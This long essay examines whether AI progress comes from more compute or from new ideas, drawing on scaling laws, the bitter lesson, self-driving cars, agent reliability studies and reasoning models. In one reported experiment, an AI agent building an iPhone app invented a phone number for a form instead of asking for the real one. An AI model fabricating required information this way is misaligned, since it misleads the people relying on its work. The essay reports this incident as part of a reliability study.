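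Sutton's explanation is that available computing power doesn't change much over the few years of a typical research project, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes vastly cheaper, and a simple method that can use it overtakes the program built on human knowledge. By then, the added knowledge has often made that program too complicated to benefit from the extra computation. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

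Much of Sutton's lesson fits the ladder. From machine learning to pretraining, each rung removed the need for people to supply something by hand, first the rules, then the features, then most of the labels. Narayanan and Kapoor measure the work this saved, and Sutton explains why that became practical. But search, which is half of his lesson, isn't on the ladder. Deep Blue succeeded through computing power, but it ran on hardware built for chess, so it did almost nothing to make the next task easier.

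### Curves for predicting text

Sutton's essay has no numbers, but a year later Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published some in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured each model's *loss*, a score for how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). If a model gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have an average loss of 0.69.

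The loss fell smoothly as the researchers increased parameters, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. When they divided the compute *C* well between model size and data, the loss was proportional to *C*^(−0.05). Ten times as much compute cut the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much. The network's shape hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

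Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times the data. The field mostly followed this advice, and several models with between 175 and 530 billion parameters were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

The advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed much of the difference to the earlier experiments' schedule for shrinking the adjustments made during training. Kaplan and colleagues had not matched this schedule to the length of each run, which made shorter runs look less effective than they could be.

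Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their rule against Gopher, an existing DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They predicted that a model a quarter of that size, trained on over four times the data with the same compute, would do better. That model, Chinchilla, beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. The largest of their 400 experimental models had only about 16 billion parameters, so the rule held for a model much larger than those it was based on.

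### The formula for GPT-3 and Chinchilla

One of the methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used was to fit a formula to their results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can always know what a writer will say next. The second term is the penalty for the model's limited size, and the third is the penalty for its limited training text. The constants *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* determine how large these penalties are and how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The published values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

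| | Parameters (*N*) | Tokens (*D*) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss (*L*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

By this calculation, GPT-3's main problem was too little data. Chinchilla's penalty for size is slightly higher than GPT-3's, and its penalty for data is much lower. OpenAI and DeepMind trained on different text, so the figure for GPT-3 is an estimate for a model of its dimensions trained DeepMind's way. Chinchilla also used nearly twice as much compute as GPT-3. Gopher, whose budget was close to Chinchilla's, comes out at 1.99.

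The constants later needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colors of dots in one of the original charts, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The original paper had rounded the constants too much, and its fitting program had stopped before finding the best values. The paper also reported margins of error so small that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. With the corrected constants, the loss is about 2.01 for GPT-3 and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which shrinks the gap between them by almost half.

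The correction did not change the practical advice. The corrected constants suggest about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, whereas the published ones implied about 70. But the correction can change other conclusions. Under the published constants, even an infinitely large model trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would do slightly worse than Chinchilla, but under the corrected ones it would do better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, because its slope can differ between regimes.

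### A rung without a new idea

The strongest evidence for the compute reading is GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), GPT-3 had the same architecture as its predecessor, GPT-2, except for a change in its attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws on. The main difference was size, as GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes it as ten times larger than any earlier language model of its kind. When OpenAI compared GPT-3 models of different sizes, performance improved fastest with size when the prompt included several examples.

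Prompting saved users at least as much work as some of the rungs on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, and it came mostly from enlarging an existing design. This is a problem for their claim that nobody can tell which idea will lead to the next rung, because sometimes the next rung may need only a larger budget, which is much easier to predict than a new idea.

Steady improvement can also look like a sudden step. Suppose a model does a long multiplication with a ten-digit answer, and its errors on the digits are independent. If it gets each digit right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Someone who checks only whole answers will see the model go from useless to useful, although its accuracy on each digit improved steadily.

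Still, progress didn't depend on compute alone. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, and found that LSTMs fell behind in long passages because they made poorer use of earlier text. Enlarging a network helps much more when the design is good, and researchers had to invent the transformer before they could enlarge it. Narayanan and Kapoor could also point out that they don't count prompting as a separate rung.

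### Aschenbrenner's straight lines

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner used this kind of reasoning to argue that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible", a claim he said required only believing in "straight lines on a graph". He estimated that the compute used to train leading models was growing a little over threefold each year and that better algorithms were adding about as much again, for a combined effect like that of ten times more compute every year. In four years, these gains had taken language models from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high school student. He expected another jump of that size by the end of 2027, which could produce models able to do an AI researcher's job.

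Aschenbrenner also relied on a third ingredient, "unhobbling", by which he meant changes that let a model make better use of abilities it already has, such as having it reason step by step or work as an agent. He put training from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, in this category. So the top rung of Narayanan and Kapoor's ladder is also in his essay, as an addition to the growth in compute. His straight lines don't predict what the next unhobbling will be.

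With a year to go, the trends Aschenbrenner extended have mostly continued. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is 25 times as much in a little over two years, while Aschenbrenner's rate would have given about 15 times. Chatbots have also turned into agents, as he expected. In Todd's review of recent forecasts, most people expected too little progress.

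It is too early to judge the prediction of AGI itself. Comparing AI systems with schoolchildren doesn't help much, since a system can solve a famous mathematical problem and still be unable to do things a high school student finds easy.

### What the curves leave out

Narayanan and Kapoor had written most of their reply before Aschenbrenner's essay came out. In "AI scaling myths", a June 2024 post on AI as Normal Technology, they described his case as "fundamentally an exercise in trendline extrapolation" and said he confused benchmark scores with real-world usefulness. They mainly object that scaling laws only predict how well a model guesses the next word. Researchers often express this as *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. By the published formula, GPT-3's perplexity is about 7.4 and Chinchilla's about 6.9, as if the models were choosing among that many equally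 likely tokens. Users care about which new abilities a model has, not its perplexity, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that no law governs these abilities.

The AI researcher Sara Hooker agrees. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss and that the results on actual tasks are murky. Hooker also found that small recent models consistently beat much larger old ones on a public leaderboard. This is good evidence against judging a model by its size, but weaker evidence against explaining progress by compute, because developers often train small models for much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that Meta used 20 times as much compute to train its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as to train the original Llama of about the same size.

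The objection is right that the formula doesn't show whether a model with a loss of 1.94 can do long multiplication. But the loss is related to a model's abilities in general. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher, although the formula puts their losses only about 0.06 apart. So a forecaster can use the curves to predict that the next model will be better, but not which abilities will improve.

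Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is that trends can end without warning. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s because manufacturers decided that going faster had too many drawbacks and too little benefit. Airplanes stopped getting faster in the 1970s, when airlines began to care more about saving fuel. In 2024, language models might have had "a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left", or none. Developers were already using most of the readily available text, and transcribing all of YouTube would add less text than people supposed, because much of it is music, still images or video game footage.

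The processor example also supports the other side. Clock speeds stalled, but total computing power kept growing because manufacturers put more cores on each chip, and graphics processors, such as the ones that trained AlexNet, offered far more parallel arithmetic. Clock speed was therefore the wrong trend to watch. Airplanes are a better example for Narayanan and Kapoor, since nothing replaced the lost gains in speed. To tell which case AI resembles, a forecaster would have to know whether developers can find new ways to turn money into ability when existing ones stop working.

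In the same post, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI researchers have always been terrible at predicting how far the current approach will go. Yet they also see "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI", which is a confident prediction of that kind. They may be right, but it fits poorly with the rest of the post.

By the end of 2024, news reports said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. Gary Marcus told TIME that the companies had "hit a wall". That December, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was premature to declare the end of model scaling. Their judgment has held up better than Marcus's. They also discussed *inference scaling*, which means using more compute when a model answers a question, for example by letting it reason at length. They expected this to help most in areas such as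 mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check.

Part of their evidence came from an experiment in which a model kept writing solutions to a coding task until a checker accepted one. When the checker made occasional mistakes, performance often peaked after about ten attempts and then declined, because each extra attempt was another chance for the checker to accept a wrong answer. Mathematicians can use proof-checking software that hardly ever makes such mistakes, which may help explain why AI has since beaten forecasts by so much in mathematics.

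### Who writes the rest of the product?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept the bitter lesson as an observation about methods, but say that for products it "has never been even close to true". Their example is again the software behind social media feeds, which has about a million lines of hand-written code.

Helens thinks events in the year after the essay's publication proved this wrong. Some companies now write very little code by hand, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 90% of its own code. Helens also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim by citing their own earlier essay. That essay argues that companies underestimated the engineering needed to turn language models into reliable products, which is a much weaker claim than "never".

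Helens is partly talking about something different from Narayanan and Kapoor. In chess and vision, the general method made the hand-built parts unnecessary, but a business still needs its rules when an AI system writes a million lines of them, and someone still has to decide what they should be. Claude Code is a scaffold that Anthropic built to let its models work as programmers. In this sense, Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that a product needs more than a general model.

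But their ladder measures human effort. If a team used to spend two years writing those million lines and can now spend a month specifying and checking them, the work takes far less effort, even though the code is still there. We can't infer the size of the saving from the 90% figure, because the remaining 10% may include the hardest parts, and reviewing code takes time too. But the figure does make the million lines a much weaker example than they were in April 2025.

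### Learning from experience

Developers have also changed how they use compute in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve a problem, an automatic check scores the result, and training makes successful approaches more likely. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. OpenAI had used a far smaller share on reinforcement learning for InstructGPT.

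Reinforcement learning gets around part of the data shortage that Narayanan and Kapoor described, because the model's own attempts become training data. In their December 2024 essay, Narayanan and colleagues were wary of the new wave of reinforcement learning. They recalled that the techniques had produced breakthroughs in Atari games a decade earlier and inspired hopes of AGI, including at the newly founded OpenAI, but had not worked far beyond games. They saw similar limits this time. Mathematics and programming have turned out to be large exceptions, though a computer can check many of the answers in both.

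Sutton doubts that language models follow his lesson. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that they use massive computation but also put in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for such learning. Sutton replied that people could always have started with human knowledge and scaled up from there, but that in practice they had become locked into relying on it.

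He has since put this a little more cautiously. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, covered in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, he said "we just have to see" whether something else will supersede language models. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they made enormous scaling possible but the internet is finite and the world is far bigger. He also objects that a language model's parameters stop changing once people start to use it. He wants agents that never stop learning, and he told the MIT audience that researchers have needed a reliable way to build them for 40 years and still lack one.

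Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", thinks AI needs at least one more new idea. He told Sequoia Capital that the essay was never an argument against sophisticated algorithms that improve with more computation. He also told Patel that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

### What compute explains

Compute explains the arrival of deep learning better than a new idea does. AlexNet largely used LeNet's design, with faster chips and more data. Compute also explains most of the step from fine-tuning to prompting.

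Growing computing power explains the lowest rungs poorly. The Manchester stored-program machine carried out roughly a thousand instructions per second, while ENIAC, three years older, could do 5,000 additions per second. The newer machine was slower but much easier to reprogram. Samuel and Rosenblatt started machine learning on computers that were weak even by 1970s standards. At the other end of the ladder, instruction tuning needed very little extra compute.

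We can't really separate the two explanations using the history since 2012, because the money, the chips, the data and the number of researchers all grew at once. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's experiments are better evidence because they changed one thing at a time, but they only measured loss. The transformer has been the dominant design for most of the past decade, which can support either explanation. Someone who believes in compute can take this as a sign that AI didn't need a better design. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the field has become stuck, and they cite research by Johan Chu and James Evans showing that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers.

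The two readings are mostly compatible as accounts of the past, since a new method often needs a lot of compute to be useful, and extra compute helps little without a method that can use it. They differ in what they imply a forecaster can know. If the next rung is like prompting, more compute could be enough to reach it, and people can see that growth coming. If it is like the transformer or instruction tuning, somebody has to think of it first. Cheap compute can speed that up too, because researchers can try more ideas and learn sooner which ones work. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore keep their claim that nobody knows what the next rung will be, but the growth of compute is a reason to expect it sooner than the long gaps between the early rungs would suggest.

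## Does contact with the real world slow the climb?

A developer who wants ten times as much computing power can usually buy it. Experience of driving through a city or treating patients is harder to get, because a system that is still learning can hurt people. Besides the history of the rungs, this difficulty is Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason to expect a long climb. They think programmer effort has fallen sharply only where mistakes do little harm and simulation is easy.

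### Translation and chess

Translation is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of a sharp drop in effort. The web already contained vast amounts of text in many languages, so developers didn't have to deploy a bad translation system to learn from its mistakes. Most of the remaining mistakes, such as a clumsy sentence in a hotel review, do little harm, though a wrong dose on a medicine label could do a lot.

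Their other example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It starts with the rules of a game and a neural network with random parameters. For any position, the network gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. AlphaZero plays a whole game against itself, and before each move it uses these numbers to search several hundred possible continuations. The search usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training then shifts the network's probabilities toward the moves the search favored, and its estimates toward the game's result. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

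DeepMind trained AlphaZero on chess for nine hours, during which it played 44 million games, or more than 1,300 per second, using about 5,000 specialized chips. After about four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time. A person who played eight one-hour games every day would need about 15,000 years to play 44 million games.

A computer can apply the rules of chess perfectly, so AlphaZero's practice games were real games of chess. AlphaZero could also lose millions of them without harming anyone.

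### Learning to drive

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe self-driving cars as a slow version of the same loop. Better cars can drive in more realistic conditions, where they collect better data, which engineers use to improve the cars again. This took over two decades because safety concerns limit how much larger each round can be than the last.

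The timeline of driverless cars fits the claim that contact with the real world slows progress. In 2004 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of desert, and the best one got a little over seven miles. Google started what is now Waymo in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the late 2010s many companies had prototypes with basic skills, but progress then slowed. In their book, as quoted by Understanding AI, Narayanan and Kapoor blame experts who "underestimated the difficulty of collecting and learning from real-world interaction data". Much of that difficulty comes from edge cases, rare situations that engineers often discover only when a car meets one on a public street.

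Narayanan and Kapoor consider travel booking and customer service far less dangerous than driving. But booking a wrong flight or issuing a mistaken refund still costs enough that companies can't let an agent learn by making millions of such mistakes.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Cameras can at least record what happens on a road, but Narayanan and Kapoor write in the book that most human knowledge "is tacit and cannot be codified", meaning that people can use it but haven't written it down and perhaps couldn't. At the mail-order company, an experienced clerk might know that complaints about "the usual problem" from one town concern a particular depot. No web page contains this fact, so a model could only learn it from the clerk, or from old letters and their outcomes.

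So they expect developers to need a separate feedback loop in each sector, and perhaps in each organization for complex work. Privacy makes it harder to combine the lessons from these loops. A hospital may be unwilling or legally unable to send its patients' records to an AI company, so lessons from one hospital may never improve a model used at another.

But new employees don't know about the depot either. They learn about it within a few weeks from colleagues and old files, and nobody thinks they can't do the job in the meantime. Tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle for a system that has to learn everything before its release, but a much smaller one for a system that can learn on the job.

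Some knowledge doesn't exist yet. To find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, researchers have to give it to people and wait five years. AI might help by choosing better drugs to test, but the trial would still take five years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in areas such as economic policy, and they think societies shouldn't let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people.

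This is a good argument against expecting AI to transform medicine overnight, but a weaker one about AGI, because human researchers also have to wait for the trial. A limit that applies equally to people and machines can't keep machines below the human level, although it can limit how much anyone gains when machines reach it.

### The teenage driver

AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that any limit the world sets on how quickly something can learn to drive must allow fast learning, because some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. It attributes the slow progress of self-driving cars to learning methods that used data inefficiently. The case for decade-long feedback loops then depends on future AI not learning from much less data than present AI,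 or at least not from less than people need. AI Futures Project sees no reason to believe this, or to put the limit at the human level in particular. It expects data efficiency to improve and thinks forecasters should estimate it.

The reply applies the same reasoning to social knowledge. Some people become excellent social scientists by reading history and talking to others, with few formal experiments. ChatGPT was having a few hundred million conversations a day when the reply came out, and a sufficiently efficient learner might learn a lot from them.

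A made-up example shows how much data efficiency could matter. Suppose a company begins with 1,000 miles of test driving, its method needs a round of 100 million miles to become good enough, and each yearly round can safely be three times as large as the last. The company will get there in eleven years. If its method needed only a hundredth as much data, it would still take seven, because the rounds grow exponentially and the early, small ones take as long as the late ones. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours at 25 miles per hour covers only 500 miles, and a system that learned that efficiently would finish within the first round.

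Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a single breakthrough would make learning efficient everywhere, and their doubt applies here too. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 post, suggests why examples in a prompt are enough for only some tasks. Learning from a prompt probably recombines concepts the model already has, whereas changing its parameters further could give it new ones.

Human beings are a counterexample, since the same brain can learn to drive, cook and practice law. That doesn't prove one algorithm is enough, because evolution may have supplied the brain with many specialized mechanisms. A commenter on the AI Futures post who had taught adults to ride motorcycles made this point. To turn right at speed, a rider has to push the handlebars briefly to the left, which few people would guess. Yet students who are told only to look where they want to go do almost everything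 else correctly. The commenter suspected that beginners were connecting skills they already had to new controls. Someone replied that these skills might come from earlier learning, and that an AI system that had already learned to walk in a robot's body might have the same advantage.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, another post from 2026, treats driving lessons as fine-tuning after almost two decades of pretraining. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours. If those hours count, the millions of hours that Waymo's cars have driven may be less than 100 times the teenager's experience, instead of more than 100,000 times. Counting the cars' simulated driving would raise the ratio again. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views the post criticizes, accepted in the comments that a teenager's life experience makes the usual comparison unfair. But he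 noted that nobody can take a known general-purpose learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of wandering around the world, and get a self-driving car. So researchers are still missing something, whether or not that should be called data efficiency.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that the AI Futures reply mostly talked past them, and they declined to answer it point by point. Their general position was that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so better technical design can't remove them. They were mainly discussing whether AI could improve itself, and they didn't address the teenage driver example. Their position is unconvincing as an answer to it, because if the bottleneck is the number of miles a car needs to learn, a car that learns more from each mile does remove it.

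### Learning to drive and proving it

A better learner can't remove the need for evidence that it is safe. Suppose human drivers have *r* fatal accidents per mile. A car that is exactly as dangerous has a probability of about *e*^(−*rm*) of driving *m* miles without one. To rule out such a car with 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 0.05, so

*m* ≥ 3/*r*

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation in 2016. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The required distance depends on how dangerous human drivers are and how confident people want to be, not on how the car learns.

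Teenagers don't have to drive 275 million miles to get a license. A short test is enough because examiners have seen millions of earlier teenagers and know roughly what a pass implies. They also accept a fair amount of danger, since American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times the fatal crash rate per mile of drivers aged 20 and over. The comparison with the teenager therefore mixes two standards, because twenty hours is enough to learn to drive passably, but Waymo has had to drive much better than that. A flaw in Waymo's software can also affect all its cars at once, while teenagers make their mistakes separately.

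In medicine, tests done away from real use can also mislead. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are part of the treatment for sepsis, so the tool was partly "predicting" what doctors had already noticed.

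### Waymo in 2026

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles for some safety comparisons with human drivers. In February 2026 the company reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. They had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo made this comparison itself, but it publishes the underlying data. The evidence on deaths is still thin, because human drivers would have been involved in only one or two fatal crashes over that distance.

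Google's project took eleven years to reach its first city, and Waymo added the other five areas in a little over five years. It also began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025. Each new place seems to take less work than the first, which is progress by the ladder's own measure. Narayanan and Kapoor's two decades may therefore be a better estimate of the time needed to build the first good driver than the next one.

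Edge cases still occur. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars were supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed thousands of them successfully, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars stopped in the road. The trouble came from having hundreds of cars in a blackout with a limited number of people to help them, not from any single dark junction, which engineers could easily have simulated.

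But simulation is improving. In February 2026 Waymo presented a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Because Genie 3 learned from a huge variety of video, the simulator can generate situations that Waymo's cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. In his conversation with Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk, Narayanan said that "truly convincing simulations" would be evidence against his speed limit. He said the strongest evidence would be a real-world skill that developers had built purely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. Waymo's simulator doesn't meet that standard, because the company built it after driving more than 100 million real miles. A competitor that reached the same safety record with a hundredth of the road testing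 would come much closer.

### Measuring reliability

Most work is less dangerous than driving but still requires dependable results. Narayanan told Cotra that the consequences of errors explain much of why some agents work and others don't. He found tools that research a question and write a report more useful than agents that shop on the web, because discarding a bad paragraph is easier than returning the wrong shoes.

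A single accuracy score doesn't show this reliability gap. Two agents can both score 80% across ten kinds of task if one always gets eight kinds right and always fails at the other two, while the other gets each kind right four times in five. A manager can give the first agent the eight kinds of task it's good at and do the rest by hand. All of the second agent's work needs checking, and its chance of doing the same daily task correctly five days in a row is only 33%.

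Early in 2025, METR found a large difference of this kind in software tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour, but it succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks about a quarter as long.

In February 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan and four colleagues published a more detailed study. They tested 14 models and measured four aspects of reliability:

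- consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with small changes, such as a reworded request
- predictability, or whether its confidence matches its chance of being right
- safety, or how much harm its failures do

Reliability had improved much more slowly than average accuracy. The researchers considered none of the four aspects solved, and only two of their twelve measures tentatively solved. Consistency and predictability were the weakest areas. Developers have since released considerably stronger models, so these results are better evidence of how the two rates of improvement compare than of what agents can do now.

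Two months later, Kapoor, Narayanan and 15 collaborators published the results of a test outside the laboratory. They asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app for breathing exercises and get it into Apple's App Store. It had to write the code, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and deal with the review. It succeeded with two errors. It couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it, so a person had to help, and it invented a phone number for the application instead of asking for one. (The finished app also has a sound switch that does nothing.)

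The agent built and submitted the app in 45 minutes, for about $25. Apple then took ten days to approve it, and the agent spent most of its total budget of about $1,000 checking whether it had been approved. This was one run of one task, but it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the outside world limits the pace. It fits less well with the idea that messy real tasks continue to take a lot of effort, since the researchers needed only about eight hours to set everything up.

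Cotra instead suspects that agents are unreliable because they lack one or two key abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning without huge amounts of data. If so, developers wouldn't have to work through every job separately, because an agent that gained these abilities could correct itself in any job. The reliability study gives her some support, as poor predictability means that agents often can't tell when they are likely to fail. Narayanan agreed that closing the gap doesn't logically have to take long, though he thinks it probably will. In their discussion of the study, he and Kapoor leave open whether general methods will improve all aspects of reliability together or whether each will need its own painstaking work.

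### General methods and their use

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the external world limits "innovation", the building of products, whereas their ladder describes methods. On this reading, their argument is a reason to expect slow progress in products such as robot taxis, but it doesn't show how long the next rung will take. In the book, they make the stronger claim that beyond some point capabilities themselves will require "prolonged periods of learning from actual interactions with people".

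The history gives little support to the stronger claim. Pretraining used text that people had already written, and AlexNet used photographs already online. InstructGPT did need contact with people, but only a small team of contractors rather than decades of trial and error. Each of these methods became general before anyone had proved it safe or reliable in a hospital or on a road.

The next rung could be different if it consists of skill at long, messy work, because the written record contains few complete examples of such work. But if the missing piece is a more efficient way to learn, researchers can look for it in games, software and simulated worlds, where failures do little harm. Forethought makes this argument in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It accepts that present algorithms would need an enormous amount of data to automate the whole economy,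 but expects AI systems doing research inside a data center to invent an algorithm that needs far less. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), the former AI governance researcher Tom Reed objects that AI research also depends on skills that take real-world experience to learn, such as designing experiments and running huge computing clusters.

Cotra told Asterisk that AI companies seem to be pursuing a middle course. After ten million attempts at video games, a system might need only 10,000 real examples, instead of ten million, to learn a lawyer's job. It would still need contact with the world, but a company could collect that many examples fairly quickly. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would be evidence against his view.

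There is much better evidence for a speed limit on the use of AI, especially where a system acts without supervision. Even in dangerous fields, people quickly adopt general models as advisers, because a human can catch the mistakes. AI Futures Project cites a survey of doctors who already used such models, 76% of whom used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The doctors in both surveys remained responsible for the decision, and replacing them would require far more evidence, as replacing drivers did.

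Contact with the real world clearly slows the use of general methods for tasks that are risky or expensive to practice. It slows the invention of those methods only if researchers can't find a way for AI to learn more efficiently. AGI requires success at risky and expensive tasks too, so developers could have the necessary method for years before they had enough evidence to show that it worked for surgery or flying planes.

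## Do reasoning models and agents count as new rungs?

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet", the top rung on their list was the instruction-tuned chatbot. They also considered what might come next, noting that many companies were trying to build models that could make long-term plans and reason about complex problems, according to Understanding AI's summary.

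OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in the same month as the book. Agents that carry out long tasks by themselves became common products in 2025. Under the ladder's definition, such systems count as a new rung if they reduce the human work needed for a new task.

### Trial and error on checkable problems

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Earlier models could do something similar when users asked. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised one model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems from 18% to 79% by adding "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models do this without being asked, and much better, because developers train them for it with reinforcement learning.

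The training needs problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or programming tasks that come with tests. Suppose a model attempts one problem eight times and gets it right twice. A right attempt scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the average is 0.25. The right attempts are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones are 0.25 below it. The training procedure changes the model's parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. Over many thousands of problems, habits that tend to produce right answers, such as checking a sum or trying another method, become more common. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a version of this method. Its model's accuracy on a competition for strong American high school students rose from 16% to 71%,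 although DeepSeek hadn't first trained it on worked examples of reasoning.

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore have to start with a pretrained model that sometimes succeeds, so reasoning models depend on the rungs below them, as instruction tuning did. Because the check covers only the final answer, the procedure also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Many kinds of work have no such check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm.

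Reasoning models removed the need for people to break a hard problem into pieces small enough for a chatbot and then put the answers together themselves.

### A model in a loop

An agent is a model that can act as well as answer. The model itself still only produces text, so the acting depends on a scaffold, which runs a simple loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, a list of available tools and a record of everything so far.
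2. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as "run this program" or "open this web page", or with a final answer.
3. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop starts again, until the model gives a final answer or runs out of budget.

The loop gives the model feedback on its mistakes. If its program crashes, the error message goes into the record, and the model can try to fix the program on the next turn. Previously, a person had to run the program, copy the error back into the chat and ask for another version. But the record can grow longer than the model can read at once, so a scaffold has to condense it or let the model keep notes. Which method it uses can matter a great deal.

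Reasoning models and agents don't help much with the mail-order company's original task of sorting letters into ten topics. The manager could already get a sorter by typing for ten minutes, and most of the remaining work was checking it. But the company sorts complaints in order to resolve them, and an agent can help with that. Given access to the order system, it can take the letter about the lamp that arrived broken and was billed twice, look up the order, find the second charge and draft a refund. In 2022 a programmer would have needed weeks to connect a sorter to the order system and write rules for the most common cases.

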